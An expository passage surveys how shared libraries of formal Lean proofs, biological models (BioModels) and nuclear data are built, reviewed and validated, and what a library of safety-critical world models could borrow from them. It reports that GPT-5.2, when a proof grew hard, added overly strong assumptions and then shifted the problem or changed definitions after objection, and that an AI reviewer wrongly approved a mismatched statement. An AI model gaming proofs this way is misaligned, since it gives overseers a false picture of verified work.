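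Poor design also makes the library slower to compile. Lean spends much of its time searching for the algebraic structures that a theorem needs. Anne Baanen reorganized how Mathlib describes structure-preserving maps so that failed searches ended sooner, which cut the work of building the whole library by 19 percent.

### Libraries that AI writes and reviews

In February 2026 Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked in *sloplib* (Buzzard 2026) what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained its own extension of Mathlib. He expected pointless definitions and proofs ten times too long, but also complete proofs of the main theorems, and he admitted he had no coherent argument against the idea. In the discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that the waste could multiply, because if each level of a theory repeats the level below it ten times in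 slightly different forms, a result n levels up is 10ⁿ times too long.

Shreyas Srinivas described a different failure. He asked GPT-5.2 to formalize a famous theorem about computers that must reach agreement. When the proofs became hard, the model added very strong assumptions to the lemmas. When he objected, it moved the problem to higher-level lemmas or changed the definitions.

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build such a library well. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. People write the roadmaps, which are mostly text documents that set out what to formalize, and review changes to them. AI systems write the Lean code. Other AI systems review each request against human-written rubrics for correctness, generality, reuse, naming, documentation and several other qualities, then approve it, request changes or block it. The rubrics include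 checks for wrong or empty statements and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which fairly describes what Srinivas's model did. A request may add at most 3,000 lines. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and updates automatically as Mathlib changes.

Asher and Pellegrino counted 6.5 million lines in Tau Ceti, nearly three times as many as in Mathlib. Tau Ceti's organizers initially regard AI-written definitions as untrustworthy and expect confidence in them to grow as contributors use them to prove more theorems and connect them to other parts of mathematics. The organizers are also developing a way to compare reviews by different models, with people and AI systems as judges.

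Lean Pool works more like Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. It collects finished projects, written by people or by AI, and keeps them compatible with current versions of Lean and Mathlib. Two projects may define the same concept differently. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reported 211 projects, of which AI had written 102, people 70, and both together 39. By late November, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page listed 406 projects with 14.9 million lines.

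Programs reject unfinished proofs and extra axioms. A language model has judged whether each formal statement matches its contributor's claim about it. The median cost of 285 such reviews was 20 cents. Six reviews by a newer service had a median price of about $89 at standard rates. Ilin reports which projects were accepted after each verdict, but nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right.

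The largest of these libraries came out on November 4. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes about 16 million lines of code that cover a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. Groups of AI agents wrote the code in parallel. The Stacks Project gives each result a permanent four-character tag, and Axiom attached these tags to the Lean versions so that readers can trace any formal statement to its source text. At Mathlib's growth rate since 2025, its reviewers would need more than thirty years to accept that much code.

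### Whether a formal statement means what its author intended

When AI writes the proofs, the main thing left for people to review is the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example. It defines the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, since defining a claim doesn't require it to be true.

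This mistake would soon be noticed, since no one could prove the claim. A claim that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can be proved. An extreme case is a theorem about the waterworks that assumes, by mistake, an inflow both above 7 m³/h and at most 6.3 m³/h. These assumptions contradict each other, so Lean can prove any conclusion from them, as it can from the contradictory axioms about leaks.

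Mismatches between a paper and its formal version are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "has a Lean proof" could easily think that the code proves its main result.

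Reading the main statement is often not enough either, because its meaning depends on the definitions it uses. In October 2026, Axiom announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The Lean statement in Tau Ceti is a few lines long, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to check only the roughly 5,600 of those lines that contain the relevant definitions.

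Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In his view, by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and there would be no proof. This reasoning is good, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose. If the definition of one of the families accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. An open conjecture has no proof to support its statement, so people have to check the statement by reading it or by proving smaller results about its definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

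Software can find the definitions a reviewer needs to check. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts at a theorem's statement and collects every definition it depends on, leaving out proofs and stopping at Mathlib. The researchers applied it to 201 main results from OpenAI's collection. One paper claims that a two-dimensional shape with certain properties exists, but the Lean version omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional. The main theorem states only that `MainStatement` holds, so a reviewer has to trace the definitions to see the omission. The tool reduced the declarations to check from 4,550 to 24. An AI reviewer with access to the whole project had reported that the statement matched, although OpenAI's own notes mention the omission. This is a single case, and Shen and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool helps reviewers catch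 more errors overall.

Such tools make it practical to divide the labor in a way that falls between Mathlib's approach and Tau Ceti's. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes such a division for a specialist library about reconstructing causes from measurements. Human experts in that field, rather than a general library's reviewers, confirm that each formal statement has the intended meaning, but nobody reads the proofs.

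### The dispute over formalizing everything

In October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* against formalizing in haste. They want almost all of mathematics formalized, and they expect AI to help. But they argue that formalizing a theorem nobody doubts is worthwhile only if people go on to use the result, and that a bad formalization is worse than none because it wastes money and discourages those who would do the work properly. Two of the seven, Johan Commelin and Kim Morrison, had sketched a library for AI contributions in late 2025, so the warning is not a rejection of AI-written code.

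Their main evidence is the sphere-packing project. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved how to pack spheres most densely in eight dimensions, and in 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing the proof with other volunteers. The company Math, Inc. offered help from its AI system, Gauss. According to the volunteers' account on the Lean community site, Gauss filled 30 gaps, including an integral they had struggled with for months, and then the company stopped communicating with them. In February 2026 the company produced the complete formal proof. Avigad and colleagues report that the volunteers tried to clean up the code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded it to write a better version, still with a lot of help from AI.

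The volunteers, one of whom works at Math, Inc., gave an earlier and more favorable account of Gauss in April, in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that Gauss had expanded the project from 20,000 to 80,000 lines in five days. Cutting that to 60,000 lines was harder than generating it. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others proved that 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated results already in Mathlib. But Gauss had also proved a general theorem about modular forms, the functions used in Viazovska's argument, that the volunteers wanted but didn't strictly need. In *Formalizing modular forms* (2026), the number theorist David Loeffler gives a larger figure for the original code and calls its quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

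So Avigad and colleagues go too far when they write that Gauss's proof contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology. The episode does support their narrower point that code written to prove one theorem is hard to turn into a library afterwards. Gauss also relied on the volunteers' definitions and detailed plan, which Hariharan and colleagues credit for part of its success. It apparently needed less help with the 24-dimensional case. Scientific American reported that Math, Inc. gave it only the published paper, and it wrote about 120,000 lines of Lean.

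Justin Asher argues the opposite in *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026). Every AI proof that builds on modern mathematics needs its prerequisites formalized, and each group currently does this for itself. OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points is short, but formalizing it took 33,000 lines when two results from number theory were assumed and 1.2 million lines without those assumptions. Asher wants to do this work once, in a coordinated public project proposed by Jared Duker Lichtman of Math, Inc. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about ten billion lines, more than 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. He also claims in *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) that Gauss's output of code grew a thousandfold in a year.

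Both sides want a library that defines each concept once and everyone can reuse, but they disagree about whether AI can build one at full speed. Asher concedes that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which established prerequisites only in the special cases it needed, would be difficult to build on, and this is evidence for the other side.

Asher later helped measure the difference through the census with Pietro Pellegrino. They compared Mathlib and two other libraries that people review with four that AI wrote with little human review: Tau Ceti, Atlas (the collection of formalized textbooks), CSLib Frontier (an extension of the computer science library CSLib) and FormalFrontier (a set of 44 smaller libraries). An "inline claim" is a fact that an author proves inside a longer proof, where nobody else can use it. A private declaration is one that other files cannot use.

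| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text in declarations used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| Physlib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

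The AI-written libraries hide more of their work from other users. Some of the difference comes from purpose. Mathlib keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, written and reviewed by people, and that archive has as many inline claims per theorem as Tau Ceti. But only 3.3 percent of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in private declarations. Age could matter too, since Mathlib's contributors have been reorganizing it for years. Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether their measurements match what reviewers mean by quality.

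The AI-written libraries differ widely in how much of their text is in declarations used only once. Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier do no worse than Physlib on this measure, while Atlas, whose agents formalized each textbook separately, does far worse. AI authorship alone therefore doesn't fill a library with single-use lemmas. There is also some evidence of reuse. In an audit of LeanEval, a benchmark of hard formalization problems, Lean Pool was the most reused outside repository, although people had written many of its projects. Axiom's library is only a month old, so it is too early to say whether other people will build on it.

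On balance, the evidence favors Avigad and colleagues on how to build a library and Asher on how fast it could grow. A plan and shared definitions seem to matter more than whether people or machines write the proofs.

### Reviewing a world model

A library of world models could borrow much of this machinery. Linters could reject an interface without units or a component without a domain of validity. A tool like Shen and colleagues' could extract the assumptions behind a safety theorem from thousands of lines of proof, so engineers could review only those assumptions. Writing about physics, Krippendorf and colleagues call the value of human review "trust by authority", the knowledge that someone other than the author has checked the content. They think mass production by AI removes this trust entirely.

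But the hope behind Tau Ceti, that definitions earn trust through use, doesn't apply well to physical parameters. People tend to discover a wrong mathematical definition when they get stuck trying to prove expected theorems that it makes false. A wrong physical parameter doesn't block proofs in this way. Suppose the waterworks' pump has worn down and delivers 4.8 m³/h, while the library still lists it at between 5.7 and 6.3. When customers draw 5 m³/h with the pump running, the model's tank gains at least 0.7 m³ an hour, while the real tank loses 0.2. A hundred more theorems that use the wrong range would all check, and would make the component look better tested than it is.

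Failed proofs catch some wrong parameters, but mostly harmless ones. A demand limit set too high makes the safety proof fail, as the cautious modeler's 6 m³/h did, so someone will look for the reason. If a contributor types 3 m³/h instead of 5, the proofs get easier and the error goes unnoticed.

AI provers make this worse, because strengthening an assumption is a quick way to finish a proof, as Srinivas found. In a world model, a prover could do this by narrowing the range of demand until the controller passes. The AI system that searches for a proof should therefore not be able to change the model's assumptions. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem followed this rule in its simplest form, since people wrote the one-line statement and Claude wrote everything else. Tau Ceti's division of labor is too loose for this purpose, because its AI systems write the definitions as well as the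 proofs.

A world-model library would also need different reviewers. Mathlib matches a request on combinatorics with someone who knows combinatorics and can judge it by reading. But a reviewer can't check by reading alone that a pump delivers 5.7 m³/h. They need the manufacturer's data sheet or, better, a log from a flow meter, and have to know which of them the contributor used. Following the example of Axiom's tags, each number in a component could carry a permanent link to the document or measurement it came from, so that a reviewer could check the number against its source.

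## Checking biological models against the papers they come from

BioModels, a public repository that the European Bioinformatics Institute has run since 2005, collects mathematical models of living systems and links them to their sources, most of which are journal articles. *SBMLtoOdin and Menelmacar* (2025) reports that it holds about 4,000 models and that its curators have checked roughly 1,000 of them against the articles. Curators check that a model reproduces the published results, which doesn't establish that the biology is correct.

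### One model's path into BioModels

Most of the checked models are in the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a standard file format. An SBML file lists a model's compartments (such as a cell and its nucleus), the substances in each with their starting amounts, and the reactions among them with their rates. A simulator converts this into differential equations much like the tank's, in which the amount of each substance changes at the rate reactions produce it minus the rate they consume it. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) counted about 280 tools that support the format.

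When an author submits a model, software checks that its units and formulas are consistent. A curator then compares the file with the article. *BioModels Database*, an earlier description of the repository, reports that the curator may change the file's structure to match. Next the curator simulates the model and tries to redraw at least one of the article's figures. A small deviation is acceptable if it doesn't affect the article's conclusions.

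The curator also annotates the model, following guidelines called MIRIAM (Minimum Information Requested in the Annotation of Models). They link each element to an entry in a public database, such as ChEBI for small molecules or UniProt for proteins, so that glucose, for example, can be identified whatever name the author gave it.

A model that passes goes into the curated branch. The non-curated branch holds models that failed, models still waiting for a curator, and models in formats that BioModels doesn't curate in detail. In 2021 BioModels did not label which of these groups a model belonged to. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the curator might be at fault for a failure, and that a public label might discourage authors from submitting. But they concede that without labels other people may repeat the same failed attempt, and modelers at a 2020 meeting asked for labels. A safety library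 would have even more reason to distinguish components that nobody has checked from components that failed a check.

### Models built from imported parts

The Physiome Model Repository, at the University of Auckland, is set up more like a code library. Its main format, CellML, describes equations and variables and has no built-in concept of a cell or a reaction. A CellML model can import parts from other files. Each project has a workspace, which keeps its version history in Git, and authors can publish a well-documented revision as an "exposure". Miller, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Revision history aware repositories of computational models of biological systems*, criticized earlier repositories for allowing only a linear series of versions, which cannot show two groups taking the same model in different directions.

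A version history can reveal edits to a model that a list of its imported parts doesn't show. Terkildsen and colleagues built a model of a contracting heart-muscle cell by importing three published CellML models, which covered the cell's electrical activity, its calcium and the force it produces. In *Semantics-Based Composition of Integrated Cardiomyocyte Models Motivated by Real-World Use Cases*, Neal, Carlson and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the combination from the same three models, but their cell produced too little force. They traced the difference to edits that Terkildsen and colleagues had made along the way, including multiplying two calcium currents by 1.5, raising an exponent in the equation for a pump from 1.5 to 4, and changing several starting values.

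### The attempt to reproduce 455 models

The best evidence on how often published models can be rebuilt comes from BioModels' curators. Tiwari and colleagues took 455 ordinary differential equation models from articles in 152 journals. The curators encoded 389 by hand from the articles and received the other 66 as SBML files from the models' authors. They counted a model as reproducible if they could redraw at least one of the article's main figures from it in different software from the authors'. Changing the software matters because rerunning the original program would repeat its bugs.

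Of the models, 233, or 51 percent, worked when built from the published information. Curators got another 40 working by finding the mistake themselves. Some articles had a minus sign where a substance was being produced, or left out a term. Others printed 0.01 instead of 0.001, or micromoles instead of nanomoles. Curators could sometimes read a missing starting concentration off the first point of a graph. For 90 models, they also tried to contact the researchers who had published them. They got replies about 27, which helped them get 13 more models working.

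That left 169 models, or 37 percent, that nobody could reproduce. Curators identified the cause for 99 of them: 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked starting conditions and 36 had inconsistent equations, with some models in more than one group. They found no cause for the other 70.

The sample wasn't random, and Tiwari and colleagues think it understates the problem, because curators were less likely to pick models that looked hopeless. The test was also lenient, since a model only had to reproduce one figure. Curators' own mistakes could have raised the failure rate, but 29 of the 66 models that authors had submitted in SBML also failed at first, about the same rate as the rest, so careless encoding by curators is unlikely to explain much. Each model took about a week on average, which is expensive for any repository.

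The rescued models need a closer look before anyone uses them for safety. Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, quote a curator's note on BioModel 836 saying that the curator had changed the values for "panic intensity" and "protection" to 0.1 "by trial and error". Trial and error is a reasonable way to recover a lost number, but the published figure was the only evidence for these values, and other values might produce nearly the same curve. If a library accepts such a repair, the component's record should mark the number as inferred.

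### What the standards would have prevented

Other standards cover what an SBML file leaves out. A Simulation Experiment Description Markup Language (SED-ML) file records which model to load, which values to change, how long to run the simulation and what to plot. A COMBINE archive, also called an OMEX file, packages the model, the SED-ML file and other files with a list of contents.

| Fault | What would prevent it | What could still go wrong |
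|---|---|---|
| The article omits a value or misprints a sign | Publishing the SBML file that the authors ran | The authors ran a wrong value |
| The article doesn't give the conditions behind a figure | SED-ML | Nobody has tested the recipe |
| "alpha" means one thing in the article and another in the code | MIRIAM annotation | The link points to the wrong entry |
| The recipe refers to a model file that readers don't have | COMBINE archive | The reference inside the recipe is wrong |

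BioModels provides a real example of the last column. About half of its curated entries already had SED-ML files when Smith and colleagues tried to run them. Almost every file failed because it referred to a "model.xml" that didn't exist. The software that generated the files could not determine the model's file name, and apparently nobody had run the files afterward. Only the five files written by hand did not have this fault.

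Smith and colleagues repaired the recipes and ran all 1,055 curated models of this type on five simulators. At least two simulators gave the same results for 932 of the models (88 percent), which shows that the programs agree with each other but not that they agree with the articles. For 579 models without a usable recipe, the researchers wrote a generic one that simulates ten units of time and corresponds to no published figure. The other 476 recipes probably redraw a published figure, but someone still has to check each one by hand. The tools for making systems biology reproducible exist but the checking is unfinished, although *From FAIR to CURE* (2026), a set of guidelines for biological models, suggests that reproducibility in the field could be called a solved problem.

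Comparing the simulators also revealed mistakes that would have gone unnoticed with only one. For BioModel 1, one simulator calculated negative concentrations because it handled its error tolerance differently from another, and its developers then fixed it. Seven models contain delays, meaning that current changes depend on earlier conditions. None of the five simulators can handle delays, but two produced output anyway, and their results differed. A file that runs without an error message may therefore not be simulated as its author intended.

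### AI as a curator

AI could reduce the week of work that each model takes. Zardo, Lauria and Tomasoni (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking LLMs for automated systems biology model replication* by giving six language models 75 articles whose biological models experts had already reproduced by hand. The system drafted a model, simulated it and corrected it in response to simulation errors. The best performer, Gemini 3.0 Pro, produced a runnable file 97 percent of the time, but only 34.5 percent of its models reproduced the published results. The test was lenient, since a model passed if at least one of its curves was off by less than a factor of two on average. Without the articles' supplementary files, the average success rate across all six language models fell from 23.3 to 8.7 percent, which fits the 2021 finding that missing values are the main obstacle.

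Newer versions did better than older ones from the same company, and stronger models have come out since. *Morpheus.AI* (2026) reports better results on a different task, building simulations of living tissue from 15 studies. Its agents met 83 to 86 percent of the criteria set for each study, in under two hours and for under $4 per model. Another language model scored the results, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of Zardo and colleagues.

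Five of the 15 studies had no published model, so the agents had to invent the mechanism. They scored almost as well on these studies (0.83 against 0.86). This is impressive for exploring ideas, but it is also a warning for a safety library, because an invented mechanism can produce the right behavior for the wrong reason and fail under new conditions.

Hancock, Anton and colleagues (*Making Models That Matter*, 2026) advise authors to declare which AI tool and version they used, and for which steps. They also point out that code that runs may still misrepresent the intended model. So far AI looks more useful for drafting the model file than for approving it. A program could check the draft automatically if authors published the numbers behind their figures, but Smith and colleagues found that authors rarely do.

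### One name for two quantities

Naming mistakes become more serious when somebody merges two models. Suppose one model describes glucose in the blood and another describes glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Both authors call their substance G and their compartment "blood".

In the glucose model, G starts at 5 mmol/l. The body supplies 0.1 mmol/l per minute and removes 2 percent of G per minute, so G stays at 5. In the glucagon model, G starts at 10 pmol/l. The pancreas releases 1 pmol/l per minute and the body removes 10 percent per minute, so G stays at 10. (The numbers are invented.)

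Coskun, Cicek and colleagues (2013), in *An online model composition tool for system biology models*, describe software that merges two substances if their names and compartments match, and keeps the first model's starting value. Applied to these models, it would create a single G that starts at 5 and takes part in the reactions of both:

dG/dt = (0.1 − 0.02G) + (1 − 0.1G) = 1.1 − 0.12G

Both original models were correct and the merged file runs, but G now climbs toward 1.1/0.12, or about 9.2, and gets most of the way there in half an hour. If G is read as glucose in mmol/l, that is well above the fasting level at which doctors diagnose diabetes.

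The software would warn that the starting values differ, but starting values differ in most pairs of models of the same substance. Units aren't a reliable clue either. In the heart-cell merger, one model gave the same volume in microliters and another in cubic micrometers.

Annotation makes the mistake visible, because one G links to the database entry for glucose and the other to the entry for glucagon. Software can still merge them, though. Coskun and colleagues' program merges substances if either their names and compartments or their annotations match, so the matching names would be enough to merge these two. SemanticSBML, the tool that *Challenges in horizontal model integration* recommends, initially matches substances by annotations alone, so it would keep them apart.

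A link to "glucose" may also be too vague, since a variable might stand for the concentration of glucose or the rate at which muscles absorb it. *Harmonizing semantic annotations for computational models in biology* (Neal, König and colleagues, 2018) describes composite annotations, which combine several entries, such as "concentration", "glucose", "cytoplasm" and "pancreatic beta cell", into one definition.

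Matching by annotation can also miss shared quantities. When Neal, Carlson and colleagues merged the electrical and calcium models of the heart cell, their software recognized 13 shared quantities and missed 11. In one of the missed matches, one model tracked how fast calcium binds to a protein and the other how fast it comes off. Most of the misses only left harmless duplicates, but the researchers had to link one match by hand to get the right result.

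### What a safety proof needs from curation

Curation can check whether a model file runs, whether it reproduces the paper's results, and whether the paper describes the biology accurately. BioModels tests whether the file runs and whether it reproduces at least one figure. Smith and colleagues consider comparing models with biological data outside the scope of curation, partly because curators would first have to obtain the original data in a usable form.

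A safety proof needs the paper to describe the biology accurately, at least within a stated domain of validity. It also needs the file to reproduce the paper, because any experimental evidence in the paper concerns the model the authors ran. If the library's version has a different sign or decimal point, that evidence no longer applies to it. Whether the file runs in a simulator matters least, since a proof works from the equations and covers every permitted input, while a simulation covers only one.

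Even a model that agrees well with experiments may not be accurate enough to support a proof. *BioModels’ model of the year 2024* (Malik Sheriff, Asari and colleagues, 2026) describes a prize-winning model of rabbit heart fibers that predicts how drugs change the heart's electrical signal. Its makers calibrated and tested it against about 588 experiments on some 560 compounds, and it reproduced 80 percent of the outcomes. A drug company can use such a model to drop risky compounds early, but it isn't accurate enough to prove that a drug never disturbs the heartbeat.

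For the model to support a proof, modelers would have to make it an over-approximation by widening its ranges to cover the other 20 percent. They would then have to test those ranges on compounds they hadn't used to set them. Hancock and colleagues require such fresh data for any validation, citing standards for models used in medical-device approval. The widened model might allow so many outcomes that no drug could be proved safe, a problem like the one the cautious modeler created by raising the limit on water demand.

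## Testing shared physical data against experiments: nuclear data libraries

BioModels' curators compare a model with an article, but nuclear engineers go further and have compared their shared data with experiments for more than fifty years. An evaluated nuclear data library is a collection of files that describe what happens when a neutron or another particle hits an atomic nucleus. Many entries are cross sections, which give the likelihood of each reaction at each energy. Others give the average number of neutrons a fission releases or the energies of those neutrons. "Evaluated" means that specialists have compared the measurements with theory and chosen one recommended value, usually with an uncertainty. People who simulate reactors, fuel stores, nuclear weapons or the production of medical isotopes use these files, and few of them measure cross sections themselves.

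The American library is ENDF/B, the Evaluated Nuclear Data File. The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group (CSEWG), a collaboration that dates from 1968, decides what goes into it and released the current version in 2024. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (Nobre, Capote and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group made this version. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reports in *JEFF-4.0 nuclear data library is now available* (2025) that the Joint Evaluated Fission and Fusion library, JEFF-4.0, came out in June 2025 after eight years of work. A JEFF Co-ordination Group chooses the files it thinks perform best, including some from other libraries. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) released the Japanese library, JENDL-5, in December 2021. It publishes corrections between releases and had reached update 18 by March 2026. Version 5.1 is in development.

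The libraries are not independent of each other. *JEFF-4.0 nuclear data library* (Jiménez-Carrascosa, 2026) lists iron, copper and chromium files from INDEN, an international network of evaluators that also supplied the files for those elements in ENDF/B-VIII.1. If both libraries give the same answer for a steel container, that is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Making the plutonium file

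Three American laboratories and INDEN produced the plutonium-239 file in ENDF/B-VIII.1. Evaluators start with EXFOR, an international database of measured nuclear reactions. To determine how often plutonium captures a neutron without splitting, they considered 15 sets of measurements from 1956 to 1977, used 12 of them, and added a more precise set from Los Alamos. The older experiments had measured the ratio of capture to fission, so the evaluators could update each result by multiplying its ratio by the newest fission cross section.

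Next they use a program based on nuclear theory to make a first estimate of the curve, including at energies nobody has measured. A statistical fit then adjusts the estimate toward the data, most strongly where the data are most precise. For neutrons of about 800 keV (thousand electronvolts), the new capture cross section is nearly 20 percent higher than in the previous release.

Evaluators also have to decide which experiments to trust. One set of old measurements implied that plutonium scatters slow neutrons up to 19 percent more often than the previous release indicated. The evaluators left this set out, partly because similar measurements on uranium had shown similar inconsistencies, and asked for a new experiment. In another case, a new type of fission detector gave results about 2 percent away from the accepted standard. The evaluators used its data to determine how fission varies with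 energy, but not how often it happens overall.

The file also needs covariances, which record the uncertainty of each value and how errors in different values are correlated. In an early test version, somebody made a mistake while combining covariances from three institutes. A program caught the mistake because some combinations of quantities had a negative variance, which is impossible.

Another mistake was harder to see. Laboratories usually measure the number of neutrons per fission relative to californium-252, and the specialists who maintain this standard had raised its uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.42 percent. A test version of the uranium-235 file still used the old uncertainty in part of the energy range, so the measurements looked more certain than the standard they were based on. The evaluators fixed this before the release, but Nobre and colleagues acknowledge that the released files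 for plutonium-240 and uranium-233 have similar faults. A shared library of world models would face the same problem whenever someone revised the uncertainty of a common reference.

An evaluator uploads the finished file to CSEWG's repository, where programs check its format and physics. At least one other specialist must approve it before it moves on. Three programs (NJOY, FUDGE and AMPX) then convert the files into tables that simulation software can use, which exposes further formatting errors. Finally, a validation committee coordinates tests of each trial version against experiments. The repository keeps the whole review discussion, but only CSEWG members can read it because of who sponsors the work. Outsiders get the files, the change logs and a long paper.

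### Criticality benchmarks

Most of the final tests concern the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, continues steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. A system with k equal to 1 is called critical. A criticality experiment brings fissile material to a steady chain reaction at very low power, so the experimenters know that k is almost exactly 1. Anyone with a good description of the apparatus can simulate it and compare the calculated k with the experimental value.

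The International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) collects these descriptions. Its 2025 handbook, published by the Nuclear Energy Agency, contains specifications for 5,184 critical or nearly critical configurations, up from 406 in 1995. The handbook also discusses experiments that the reviewers found unacceptable, but gives no benchmark specifications for them. Users therefore don't have to repeat the assessment, as they do with BioModels' unlabeled failures. Coverage is uneven. Percher (2025) counts 1,827 configurations with low-enriched uranium but only 244 with uranium-233.

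Testers divide the calculated k by the measured one, or subtract, and express the difference in pcm, where 100 pcm is 0.001 in k. They can score a library by adding up the squared differences, each divided by the square of its experimental uncertainty. On a standard set of 119 benchmarks, ENDF/B-VIII.1 scored better than both its predecessor and JEFF-3.3. Jiménez-Carrascosa reports that JEFF-4.0 clearly improved on JEFF-3.3 over 3,191 cases and performed about as well as ENDF/B-VIII.1.

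The benchmarks contain errors too. *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019) examines 18 simple experiments with highly enriched uranium and no reflector. For the spherical ones, three libraries gave practically the same k and the same disagreements with the measurements. The researchers concluded that the errors were in the experiments or their descriptions, and that no change to the nuclear data could remove them.

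### A release that power companies could not use

The previous American release, ENDF/B-VIII.0, came out in 2018 and did well on criticality benchmarks. But as a reactor's fuel burns, uranium-235 is used up, plutonium builds up, and k falls. How fast k falls determines how long the reactor can run before refueling, so errors cost money. Researchers at Oak Ridge found that k fell about 500 pcm further with VIII.0 than with the older ENDF/B-VII.1, which power companies used and which agreed well with their reactors. Nobre and colleagues write that VIII.0 had better physics but that the industry could not accept it without expensive adjustments.

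The evaluators nearly repeated the mistake in the next release. They built its first trial version mostly around criticality benchmarks, and in one simulated fuel assembly it gave a k up to 600 pcm below the result from ENDF/B-VII.1. They traced most of the difference to plutonium, particularly its ratio of capture to fission for neutrons between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. This ratio was 0.624 in ENDF/B-VII.1 and 0.653 in the trial version. They lowered it to 0.623, and the final release largely recovered the old performance.

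Because a new library can match an older one and still mispredict a reactor's behavior, a Slovenian group also simulated 32 fuel cycles of the Krško power plant and compared the results with the plant's measurements. The new release predicted cycle lengths better than earlier versions had.

It also made other predictions worse. For 158 benchmarks with plutonium dissolved in liquid, the calculated k was on average 451 pcm too high with ENDF/B-VII.1, almost exactly right with ENDF/B-VIII.0, and 236 pcm too high with ENDF/B-VIII.1. Matching the burned-fuel data seemed to require more neutrons per fission in plutonium, and matching the solution benchmarks seemed to require fewer, so the evaluators compromised. Since plutonium nuclei are the same in both, the conflict means that something else is wrong, either in the library or in the experiments, and the evaluators don't yet know what.

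### From benchmarks to a safety limit

Suppose an engineer wants to store containers of fissile material in a rack and must show that no chain reaction can start. Simulating the rack gives a value of k, but the data and the software have errors, so a result just below 1 isn't good enough. The engineer simulates similar benchmarks to find out how large the errors are, and then sets an upper limit on the calculated k. With illustrative numbers:

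| Step | Amount | Limit on k |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | | 1.000 |
| Bias: calculations of similar benchmarks come out too low on average | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| Uncertainty of the bias | −0.008 | 0.987 |
| Administrative margin | −0.050 | 0.937 |

The first subtraction corrects for the known bias in the calculations. The second allows for the benchmarks' scatter and for the possibility that the rack differs from the average benchmark. The third, by far the largest, is a fixed allowance for unidentified errors. A rack with a calculated k of 0.930 passes and one with 0.940 fails, although both are well below 1. Analysts normally also add an allowance for the simulation's statistical error to the calculated k before comparing it with the limit. If the calculated k values for the benchmarks had been too high on average, a cautious analyst would have set the bias to zero instead of raising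 the limit.

The modeler of a formal component could widen its range in the same way, by the measured bias, the uncertainty of that bias and a fixed margin. A safety proof would then cover those errors, but it would still depend on the modeler's judgment that the margin is large enough.

The calculation also depends on which benchmarks count as similar. Analysts first compare the fissile material, its form, the surrounding materials and the energy of the neutrons that cause most fissions. A more exact measure is c_k, the correlation between the errors in k that uncertain nuclear data cause in two systems. Analysts compute it by combining the sensitivity of k to each cross section in both systems with the library's covariances. A c_k of 1 means that any error in the data would shift k in both systems in the same direction and proportion. Analysts often look for 0.9 or more.

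Because c_k is calculated using the covariances, it can change even if neither system does. For spent fuel storage, Nobre and colleagues expect ENDF/B-VIII.1 to raise c_k for experiments with low-enriched uranium and lower it for experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium. An engineer who switches to the new release may therefore have to choose different benchmarks and recalculate the limit.

### The right k from the wrong cross sections

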